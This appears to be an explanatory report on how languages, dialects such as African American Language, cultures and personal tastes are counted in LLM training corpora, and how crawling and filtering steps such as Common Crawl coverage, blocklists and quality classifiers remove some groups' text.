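# Minority groups and personal tastes in AI training data, and how well models serve different users

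## How people come to be recorded in training data, or missing from it

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from examples, most of which come from a web corpus, a very large collection of text or code copied mostly from public web pages. People who write little, or who write where copying programs can't reach, leave fewer examples than people who write a lot on public pages. Researchers want to know how large this difference is and whether it matters to the people who later use the model. A speaker of a small language, or a programmer with unfashionable habits, may get less relevant and less useful answers than other people do.

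Models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole corpus. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, building the base model took over 90% of all the computing. Post-training covers the later stages, in which the model learns to follow instructions, to reason and to give answers that people like. To teach it which answers people like, developers collect preference data by showing a person several responses to one request and recording which one the person chose. They use those records to train a reward model, which scores how much people would like a given response, and then train the main model to produce responses with high scores. A finished model is therefore shaped by the many people who wrote the corpus and the far fewer who chose between responses, and a group can be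 scarce in either set.

Pretraining data is chosen from billions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers use filters, which are automatic rules or classifiers that select the documents to keep. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every data selection method into two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, such as the likelihood that it is a Wikipedia article. A selection mechanism then uses that number to determine whether to keep the document (for example, if it scores above 0.9) or how many copies of it to include in the corpus. Choosing which documents to keep is usually called filtering, and choosing how many copies to include is usually called mixing.

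### Common Crawl

A crawler is a program that collects web pages by following links and saving what it finds. Some of the largest companies run their own. Almost everyone else who discloses their sources starts from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and lets anyone use the archive for free. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the collection at over 300 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl held 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains.

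Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer about how its archive came to be so widely used. The archive is free and huge, and collecting a billion pages independently is hard work. More than 80% of the text used to train GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which the first ChatGPT descended, came from Common Crawl, and later developers included it partly so that they could compare their models with earlier ones. Common Crawl's staff reject the popular idea that the archive is a copy of the internet. It holds only a sample of pages from each domain, and they do not claim that the sample represents the web, let alone the world's population.

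### Five gates

A person's writing has to meet five conditions before a model can learn much from it, and the first is that the person is online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76% of the world's people use the internet and 2 billion do not. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, and 82% in cities and 63% in rural areas. The gap between men (79%) and women (74%) is smaller. These figures count any kind of use, so they include people who only watch videos on a phone and write nothing.

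Much of what people type goes into private messages, closed groups and sites that require a login. Common Crawl does not include pages behind logins, which rules out a lot of social media. Organisations produce much of what remains. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page in English and found that three-quarters belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, people in the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media formed the largest occupational family. Most of the sites that the researchers could place came from the United States or the United Kingdom. The study leaves out sites with no "about" page, so it is less informative about forums and comment threads, where people without their own website write.

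Whether a crawler then finds the page depends largely on links. Since 2017 Common Crawl has chosen its pages almost entirely by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a domain is to all the others in the network of links. In the usual definition, a domain's score rises by 1 for each domain that links directly to it, by a half for each domain two links away, by a third for each domain three links away, and so on. Domains with high scores are more likely to enter a crawl, and the crawler fetches more of their pages. If nobody links to a village association's site, it will score low however good it is. The crawler also runs from the United States, so multilingual sites tend to serve it their English version. Common Crawl has asked native speakers to review links in their languages before it adds them to its starting list, which should help a little.

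Nobody knows the size of the whole web, but a crawl's coverage of a country's domains can be checked against the national registry. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compared lists of domains built from Common Crawl with the registries of five countries. The lists covered 13.4% of registered domains in Germany and 31.0% in Poland, where Lawenda had supplemented the list from earlier crawls and other links. These percentages understate coverage because many registered domains are dead. Counting only working domains gives a fairer comparison. In a random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains, 7,787 answered a request, and at most 2,254 of those (29%) were on the Common Crawl list for the same summer.

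Site owners can also block crawlers through a file called robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 9.5% of the million most visited sites block Common Crawl's crawler. Blocking rates differ by type of site, with 4% of shopping sites and 34.2% of news outlets blocking OpenAI's crawler. Among news outlets, 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting block it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. The person who wrote a page may have had no part in the decision to block crawlers. Lawenda reports that on the Czech list, the default settings of platforms and hosting firms account for 78% of all opt-outs from AI training.

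Most of what a crawler collects never reaches a model, and *Olmo 3* documents the losses unusually well. Its developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, adult sites, odd lengths and excessive repetition, together with a classifier that kept only English, cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. Much of this was routine cleanup, since two-thirds of the documents that passed the filters were exact duplicates. But the English classifier also excludes everything written by someone who writes only in Somali.

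Another classifier scored the remaining pages for "quality". The developers trained it with explanations from a Reddit forum and several collections of chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. Older filters used Wikipedia, or pages that Reddit users had linked to, as examples of good text. All these filters score a page by how closely it resembles examples that someone chose, so a careful page in a different style can score badly. Lucy and colleagues found that some of these classifiers in practice filter by topic.

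Developers also give different weights to the documents that pass. For *Olmo 3* they sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality. They trained many small models, each on a different mix of sources, to predict which mix would do best on a set of test tasks. The chosen mix greatly raised the share of science, mathematics and software. Within a topic, the highest-scoring text could appear up to seven times, while the lowest tiers were dropped. The developers used only 3.15 billion of the 9.67 billion web documents, but included the collection of computer code about three times over. When they used a different set of tests, the best mix changed. Writing therefore gets more weight if it helps with existing tests, and the tests here favoured science, medicine, mathematics and code.

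One team's choices about data can also affect many models. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), about 70% of which comes from a collection that the chip company NVIDIA released. *OPEN-1B* (2026) combines four public collections and relies on the original compilers' filters instead of filtering again. Any page those compilers removed is therefore missing from the combined data too, unless it was added some other way.

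### An invented example

Losses at successive stages multiply, so the total loss is easy to underestimate. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a population, and 60% of its members are online, compared with 90% of everyone else. Its online members each write half as much public text as other people online. Crawlers collect the same share of text from both groups, but filters then keep 60% of the group's text and 80% of the rest. If each online person outside the group writes one unit of text, the figures for a population of 100 are as follows.

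| After this step | The group | Everyone else | The group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 people | 90 people | 10% |
| Being online | 6 people | 81 people | 6.9% |
| Writing in public | 3 units | 81 units | 3.6% |
| Filters | 1.8 units | 64.8 units | 2.7% |

The coverage ratio is a group's share of the corpus divided by its share of the comparison population, so a ratio of 1 means the group is represented proportionally. Here it is 2.7 divided by 10, or 0.27. No single step was drastic, but the losses compounded. Per head, the group kept two-thirds as much as others at the first step, half as much at the next and three-quarters as much at the last, which left it with a quarter as much as others overall.

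By the same arithmetic, filters that treated everyone alike would raise the group's share only to 3.6%, because most of the loss happened before filtering. Mixing could also lower the share, to about 1.4% if the developers used everyone else's text twice and the group's once.

### What it means to be represented

Coverage ratios are hard to measure because "represented" can mean at least four things. A corpus may hold text by a group, text about it, text in its language, or text that expresses its preferences. For Somalis, text by the group includes the English blog of a Somali nurse in London. Text about them includes foreign newspaper reports to which no Somali contributed. Text in Somali may come from a translator at an aid agency. Text that expresses Somalis' preferences, such as how bluntly a stranger should give advice, may be rare in any language, since people seldom write down what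 they take for granted.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that C4, a widely used English corpus, leans heavily toward Wikipedia, patents and US news. Such a corpus could hold plenty of text about a minority that its members did not write. Language is easier to count than authorship, because a program can usually recognise a page's language, whereas web pages rarely identify their authors. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of Somali web text, lists its writers' demographics as unknown and "not recoverable". A count of Somali text therefore gives at best a rough idea of how much Somalis wrote, and an even rougher idea of what they like.

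For personal preferences, population counts are missing as well as training data counts. Censuses and language surveys give at least an estimate of how many people speak Somali, but no census counts the people who want short answers, dislike exclamation marks, or prefer dense web pages. Opinion surveys measure some values but seldom cover preferences like these. Informed people differ on such subjective preferences, and no answer is correct for everyone. The preferences also vary in degree and by occasion, and some people discover theirs only when they see an alternative.

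Minority tastes also do not correspond to demographic groups. Suppose one person in five, in every country and age group, wants answers without words of encouragement. A corpus with perfect demographic balance could still badly underrepresent that taste, because the members of each group who write may be less likely to share it. Almost everyone has some minority taste. If ten tastes were independent and 70% of people shared the majority view on each, fewer than 3% would be in the majority on all ten.

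### What can go wrong for the user

Suppose a woman in a Kenyan market town asks a model how to save for school fees. The answer might be wrong, for example about what the local school charges. It might be correct but irrelevant, such as a description of a savings plan open only to Americans. Or it might be correct and workable but still not what she would choose, because it sounds like a cheerful lecture or assumes that her own children come before the nephews she also supports.

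Each of these problems takes different evidence to detect. A grader can catch the false fee with an answer key. Seeing that the American savings plan doesn't apply to her requires some knowledge of her circumstances, which test questions usually leave out. Only she can say whether the tone and priorities suit her. The problems also need different fixes. Adding a sentence about where she lives may make the advice relevant, but it will not supply a fact that the model never learned.

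A low coverage ratio does not by itself establish any of the three. The corpus behind *Olmo 3* has about 5.9 trillion tokens, and in a corpus that size the invented group's 2.7% would still be some 160 billion tokens. That might be plenty for learning the group's language and the facts of its members' lives, where the absolute amount of text plausibly matters most. It might be much less useful for learning their tastes, if a model's default output depends on which taste is most common.

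## Counts of languages, dialects and cultures in training data

Coverage figures come from programs that label documents and count the labels. A few wrong labels hardly change the count for a common category, but they can make up most of the count for a rare one, and the groups that researchers most want to count are usually rare. Suppose a crawl holds 800 million pages in English and 5,000 in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. If a program labels one English page in 100,000 as Dagbani, it will report 13,000 Dagbani pages, 8,000 of which are in English.

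### How programs recognise a language

A language identifier compares short runs of letters on a page with those typical of each language it covers, and picks the most likely match. Common Crawl has used one called CLD2 since 2018. According to Common Crawl, it covers 160 languages and can report up to three per document. The world has about 7,000 languages, so pages in most languages will get a wrong label or none. CLD2 also needs a reasonable amount of text, and is designed for web pages of at least 200 characters, according to the notes that come with the program (Sites, 2013).

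Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) lists some mistakes that existing language identifiers make on real web pages. One labelled an English reference to a Nigerian news article, full of Nigerian names, as Dagbani. A French list of hotel ratings was labelled as Maltese, and a French blog greeting typed in alternating capitals was labelled as no language. To help developers find such errors, Common Crawl and groups of native speakers spent nearly two years labelling web text in 109 languages by hand. Text that mixes two languages is also hard to identify, and few tests cover it. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) adds one for 13 language pairs.

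Pages labelled by language can be indexed for searching. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* describes an index of the 2.19 billion pages in the April 2026 crawl, which anyone can query by language or domain for a few cents. Other indexes let users search the text itself. *Infini-News* (2026) covers 1.3 billion news articles, and its monthly counts for small languages are ten thousand to a million times lower than those for English or Spanish. In some months the crawler found only one publisher in a given language, or none. Searching by language repeats any errors the language identifier made, while searching for a phrase misses other spellings and doesn't show who used it.

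### Web pages compared with speakers

English is the most common language by every measure, but the size of its lead depends on what is counted. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, reports that nearly half of web addresses are in English and that languages of poorer countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) compares two counts from July 2026. The survey company W3Techs found English on 49.6% of websites, while Common Crawl's statistics showed it on 40.6% of pages. Both figures can be right because W3Techs counts each site once, however many pages it has.

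*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The coverage ratio is the first share divided by the second.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
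| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 |

English does not have the highest ratio, because many people who speak it as a second language write mostly in their first. Arabic has the lowest ratio, 0.16, because its share of the July 2026 crawl was 0.65% and a proportional share would be 4.1%. In a crawl of two billion pages, about 13 million would be in Arabic, rather than the proportional 82 million. By the same figures, English has almost fourteen times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. The count also does not distinguish standard written Arabic from the regional varieties that people speak at home.

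Some widely spoken languages make up far less of Common Crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* is an automatically generated report, so it calls for some caution, but it quotes Common Crawl's table for August 2026. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, had 0.0127% of pages, roughly a sixtieth of its share of the world's population. The 1.7 billion in the title is much less reliable, because the report has speaker counts for only 7 of the 122 language labels it covers.

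The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet, or OBDILCI (2025), combines indirect indicators instead of counting pages, and gets very different figures for the web itself. It estimates that only 20% of web content is in English and 19% is in Chinese, with Arabic and Hindi at around 3.5% each and a margin of 20% either way. W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by site elements* (2026) puts Hindi on less than 0.1% of websites, so the two figures for Hindi differ by a factor of at least 35.

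Some of the gap may come from multilingual sites. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages each on average, and Common Crawl's crawler tends to receive the English version. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation and grammar, also warns that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

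The disagreement affects which remedy would help more. If OBDILCI's estimate is right, the coverage ratio for Arabic is about 0.85, which means Arabic speakers write nearly their share of the web and the crawler misses most of it. Better crawling would then help more than encouraging people to write. But Common Crawl's count is the better guide to what a model has learned from, because so many developers start from its pages.

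Another problem is that token counts understate the shortage of Bengali text. In *Structural Silence*, Roy and Roy (2026) report 67 English tokens for every Bengali one, comparing a 2-trillion-token English collection with the 30 billion Bengali tokens in a separate Indian collection. They offer this as an order of magnitude, since no single corpus has that ratio. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, suit Latin letters better than Bengali script. In Roy and Roy's illustration, an error message that takes 5 tokens in English takes 13 in Bengali. A billion tokens of Bengali therefore contain less writing than a billion tokens of English.

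Persian had 0.70% of pages in July 2026, yet one Persian corpus holds 72.9 billion tokens. Mortazavi and colleagues argue that calling Persian "low-resource" misdescribes its problem. Ordinary web text is plentiful, but clinical notes, contracts, private conversation, preference data and examples labelled by specialists are scarce. A Persian speaker might get fluent answers from a model trained on very few records of which answers Persian speakers like.

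Governments can supply a sizable share of the text in a small language. In FineWeb-2, a large multilingual corpus, state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

### African American Language in twelve corpora

Dialects are harder to count than languages because a dialect shares most of its words with the standard variety. The most detailed attempt concerns African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed varieties of English that many Black Americans speak. In AAL, "He be driving" means that he drives regularly. Researchers in this area often use the name White Mainstream English (WME) for the variety treated as standard.

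Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for AAL in twelve open, mostly English corpora. They used an existing classifier, trained on tweets, that estimates how closely a text's wording matches the usage of different demographic groups, and they counted a document as AAL if that was the most likely label. They labelled eight corpora in full and a 250-gigabyte sample of each of the four largest. C4 appears twice below because they also examined a version without its block list, which excludes any page containing a listed word.

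| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is lightly filtered, while FineWeb-Edu keeps only educational pages. Comparing the two versions of C4 shows that its block list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled AAL. Sentences that leave out "is" or "are", as in "he running", were the most common AAL feature before the block list was applied and much less common afterwards.

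The Black share of the US population is a poor denominator for these shares, because no census counts AAL speakers and many of them use WME when they write in public. Still, the shares are so low that the choice of denominator hardly matters. Even if AAL made up only 1% of the English that people naturally write online, its coverage ratio in C4 would be 0.07.

Even that is probably an overestimate, because many of the classifier's hits were wrong. Three native AAL speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 of the texts it had selected from C4. They found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a 50–60% probability of being AAL, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier had evidently learned words associated with Black American culture as well as how AAL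 speakers build sentences, so a page containing only rappers' names gets a very high score.

The judges found AAL in about 42% of all the texts they reviewed that scored above 50%. If that rate held for everything the classifier picked out, the true share of AAL in C4 would be nearer 0.03% than 0.07%. Documents the classifier missed would raise that figure. It would probably miss a long news story in WME that quotes an AAL speaker for two paragraphs, and the audit gives no estimate of how many such documents there are.

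### How much of the AAL was authentic

The judges thought 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Of these, 70% did not look as if a person had written them. Others came from corporate social media accounts that had borrowed the style to sell something, or from forum users who exaggerated it. Some of the 51% are likely to be genuine, because in earlier work by some of the same researchers, people rated 21% of AAL texts known to have human authors as unnatural or probably not human.

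Rap lyrics are another large source. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. The true overlap could be higher because no collection of lyrics is complete, but some matches may be coincidental, since eight tokens is only about six words. Lyrics are real AAL, but few people ask a chatbot everyday questions in that style.

The judges thought 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes and 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to generate. Both figures are weak because the judges barely agreed on them. Deas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75 for whether a text contained AAL features and 0.62 for whether a native speaker wrote it, but 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping. Even people who share a dialect and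 a profession can disagree about what demeans speakers of that dialect, so three judges are too few to settle what AAL speakers in general would want removed.

### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 automatic filters on web text from RedPajama-v2. Some detect English, some detect toxic language, and others score quality. They took 235,490 texts that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAL and the same number rated at least 80% likely to be WME. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL texts lower scores, making them more likely to be thrown out. Surprisingly, two of the other three had Wikipedia, a standard example of WME, among their examples of good writing.

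The result of 13 out of 16 is good evidence about how filters treat documents that this classifier calls AAL, but weaker evidence about how they treat people who write in AAL. In C4, the judges found AAL features in under a third of the texts that the classifier rated above 80%. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" texts in the test were something else, including lists of search terms that a good filter should remove. The "AAL" texts were also shorter on average than the WME texts, and length affects some filters.

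A second test used 11,787 passages of recorded conversation, 10,000 song lyrics and 50,000 tweets, all of known origin. Eleven of the filters were most likely to keep the conversation, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics. It is encouraging that filters tend to keep the most natural AAL at higher rates, but transcripts of everyday talk are rare on the web. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter. On this evidence that seems right, because a filter can't keep conversations that the crawler never found.

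### Tagging culture with another model

Researchers can't identify culture from letters or grammar, as they can a language, so they ask a language model to read and label each item. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Culture Funnel* for 5.6 million items from ten public pretraining and post-training datasets. The model, Command-A, labelled each item's subject, the place it concerned and any cultural content. It also labelled the task for post-training data. A separate program identified each item's language.

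"Cultural" is a broad label here. It covers cultural knowledge (why pilgrims visit Lumbini), social dynamics (advice on approaching strangers in America), preferences (regret about Brexit), bias, and general culture, which includes food, holidays and requests for translation. As a result, 95% of translation requests count as cultural, including one to translate a fantasy battle between a knight and a king into Brazilian Portuguese.

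| Dataset | Contents | Share tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web pages for pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions, partly machine-made | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Prompts for preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning problems | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instructions written by a multilingual community | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference data from a multilingual community | 50.3% |
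| ShareLM | Conversations that chatbot users donated | 23.9% |

Sahu and colleagues conclude that cultural content narrows as training proceeds. They attribute much of this to subject matter, since 42% of the tagged Dolci prompts are mathematics. But subject matter explains only part of the drop. If Dolci had the same mix of subjects as the web pages, about 26% of it would have been cultural, still far below 65%. Within the humanities and arts alone, the cultural share falls from 88% of web pages to 49% of Dolci prompts.

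The researchers deliberately sampled languages evenly, so the 65% does not describe a typical corpus. They took 100,000 English documents and up to 10,000 in each other language, which makes English only about an eighth of the sample, compared with two-fifths of Common Crawl. A developer who trains mostly on English pages could have a quite different figure. The comparison is also between whole web pages and prompts alone. A page of several thousand words has more chances to mention a festival than a two-line request does, and a request for a wedding story may have no cultural content until the model answers it. However, the researchers left out much of Dolci's code before tagging, so the cultural share of the full set must be below 12%.

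The donated conversations are a more useful comparison because they are also prompts. About 24% of what these users typed was cultural, twice the share in Dolci and thirty times the share in the reasoning set. People who donate their chats may not be typical users, but the gap suggests that culture makes up a smaller share of post-training data than of what users type.

### What more languages add

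Sahu and colleagues added languages to a dataset one at a time, starting with English and continuing in order of size. The share of cultural content soon stopped rising, while the number of different places mentioned kept growing. Translation increases neither, since a mathematics problem about apples has the same content in Swahili. Aya has a high share of cultural content because people in many countries were asked to write their own instructions.

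Place labels also show imbalances that a language count would miss. Among cultural documents in Spanish, 31.5% concern Spain and 13.5% Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Spain therefore has about six times as many documents per inhabitant, and a Mexican who asks in Spanish about a lease or a school might get an answer that applies to Spain. For Amharic, 73% of the cultural documents concern Ethiopia, as one would expect.

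These labels record where a text is set, not where its author lives. India comes first in both the web sample and Dolci. Its rank in the web sample is probably due partly to the even sampling of languages, since India has many written languages.

### How far to trust the tags

Three people checked a subset of the tags in each of several languages. Sahu and colleagues report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, for which a common minimum is 0.67. For culture, agreement between the human annotators ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, with English at 0.32. The model's agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Agreement about places was much higher, usually above 0.7.

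The researchers reply that the model disagrees with people about as much as people disagree with one another, so the tags are good enough for large trends. That is reasonable for a gap of 65% against 1%, but less convincing for 12% in Dolci against 18% in UltraFeedback, where a slightly different definition of culture could reverse the order. A better tagging model would not settle cases where three people cannot agree on whether a text is cultural.

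### A training test with the tags

Sahu and colleagues also tried to use their tags to improve a model. They translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages and worked with small models of 3.35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They first trained a finished model further on only the cultural items, about 15% of the data. Its score on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, rose by 0.2 points, while its mathematics score fell by 5.

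The other approach kept all the data and attached the tags to it. Each training answer began with tags for the prompt's subject, place and so on. Half the prompts ended with the same tags, and the other half had none, so that the model would learn to supply them itself. Compared with a model trained on the same data without tags, the tagged model scored 8 points higher on NormAd (73.4% against 65.4%) and 6 points higher on a test of social bias. Its performance in mathematics did not change. It scored 1 point lower on BLEnD, which asks about everyday facts such as what people eat in a given country.

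Labelling seems to have helped the model apply what it had already learned about norms, without teaching it new facts. That fits the data, since translated English prompts contain few facts about daily life in places such as northern Nigeria. The experiment cannot show that the cultural tags caused the gain, because the model received labels for subject, task, place and language at the same time.

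### Collecting what is missing

Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. By September 2025, 67 volunteers had helped add more than 4,700 web addresses for content in other languages to the crawler's starting list. Each address can lead to many more pages, but the effort is tiny compared with the size of a monthly crawl.

Larger organisations have made bigger promises. Cheney (2024) reported in *Want inclusive AI?* that the nonprofit data.org had announced a coalition to digitise languages. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation convened another, with 60 partners that include Anthropic, Google, the OpenAI Foundation and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Their joint commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (Gates Foundation), aims to let 3.4 billion more people use AI in their own language and voice within five years. In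 the first year, the partners plan to work on open datasets, tests to track progress, and practical tools.

*Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives an example of the harm the coalition hopes to prevent. A model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her waters have broken as "thrown away water". An Anthropic executive told Pollard that the company's products lag in many African languages. Google is already paying for more than 150,000 hours of recorded speech from every district of India. Recordings like these could reach people who seldom write and whom better web crawling would not help.

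It is too early to judge the coalition. Its governance was still unsettled at the launch, and the joint commitment does not specify how much data each partner will provide. A secretariat will track each partner's own promises.

The partners want open licences, so that any developer can use the data, but they also want consent, local ownership and "data sovereignty", meaning that a community controls what happens to its data. An open licence helps a small company in Kigali that could not afford to negotiate with forty villages. But it also lets a foreign company use the same recordings for a product that the villagers dislike, and once people have copied a dataset, nobody can really withdraw it.

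The Mozilla Data Collective, one of the partners, puts more weight on control, letting communities share datasets on terms they choose. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told Pollard that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on language data taken from the internet. Deas and colleagues similarly argue that collecting more AAL text without its speakers' involvement could expose private lives or add to the caricatures already in the corpora. Asking permission will slow collection, and the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. But a community that supplies its own recordings can also identify which ones sound like its members, and the AAL audit suggests that a classifier is a poor substitute for their judgment.

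## Tests of whose text the filters remove

Most filters are simple programs because they have to process billions of pages with little computation. Anyone who knows the details of a filter can rebuild it, run it on pages by or about people they can identify, and count the pages it removes, but those details are often hard to get. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on English language models and found that most developers do not release their filtering programs. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention any method for filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data. Audits therefore test the filters of open or older models, and the filters of commercial models may behave differently.

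### How the filters work

The crudest filter is a word blocklist. C4's developers used a public list of "dirty" and "naughty" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, so it can remove a page of advice on contraception along with pornography. According to counts in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the blocklist removed 8% of C4's documents but 21% of its text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

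Other rules filter pages by form rather than topic. One widely copied set comes from Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind language model. Lucy and colleagues ran these rules on one page from each of the 10.3 million websites in *AboutMe* and counted the pages that failed. A page can fail more than one rule.

| Rule | A page fails if | Pages failing |
|---|---|---|
| Length | it has fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000 | 20.1% |
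| Repetition | too much of it repeats (for example, over 30% of its lines are duplicates) | 13.4% |
| Common words | it has fewer than two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" | 9.7% |
| Letters | a fifth or more of its "words" contain no letter | 3.5% |

Language identifiers also act as filters. They give each page a score for English, and developers remove pages that score below a chosen cutoff. C4's developers required 0.99 from one identifier, while Meta's required only 0.5 from another for the first LLaMA models. Developers usually score the page as a whole, so a Seoul bakery's page with the same paragraph in Korean and English may be removed even if its English is fine.

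OpenAI trained GPT-3's quality classifier on two sets of text. The good examples were Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the other set was a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier learns a weight for each word or short phrase, positive if it is more common in the good examples and negative if it is more common in the other set. It scores a new page by adding up the weights and converting the total into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples, without checking whether what the page says is true.

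Some developers instead train a small language model on Wikipedia and discard the pages it predicts worst. Toxicity classifiers work much like quality classifiers, except that they learn from comments people have labelled as abusive or harmless.

### The C4 blocklist

Dodge and colleagues' audit was one of the first to examine text that a filter had removed. They took 100,000 of the documents removed by C4's blocklist and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others were about science, medicine, law and politics.

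Dodge and colleagues labelled each document by dialect, using a classifier trained on tweets like the one Deas and colleagues later used. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned. This step alone cut the ratio of African American English to White-aligned documents by more than a third.

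Since such labels are often wrong, the 42% may overstate the loss of everyday writing by AAL speakers.

The blocklist was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They classed 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones as non-offensive or non-sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. So the list mostly caught the kind of page it was meant for, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text. They pointed out that a listed word can be an insult from one speaker and friendly from another, and that plenty of hateful writing contains no listed word.

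### GPT-3's filter and school newspapers

"Quality" is a vaguer target than a blocklist's, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested what GPT-3's quality classifier measured in practice. They rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using 240 million words each of curated text and unfiltered web text, and it told the two apart 91.7% of the time. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this test because they share a genre but come from different neighbourhoods, which the census describes.

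Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest, but together they can add up. A school's average score was one point higher for every 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas, every 17 percentage points more of local adults with degrees, or every doubling of house prices. By the study's estimates, a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would average about 11 points out of 100 more than one in a wholly rural county where 20% do and houses cost a quarter as much.

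Subject matter made a much bigger difference. Among opinion pieces, one about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, 1% of the web domains supplied three-quarters of the documents, and the most common were large British and American news outlets. A student's article about the election scores higher because it reads more like those outlets' writing than a restaurant review does.

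Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgments of quality. Articles from news outlets with good and bad records for accuracy scored about the same. The scores of essays from an English exam correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement) and depended heavily on which question the essay answered. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

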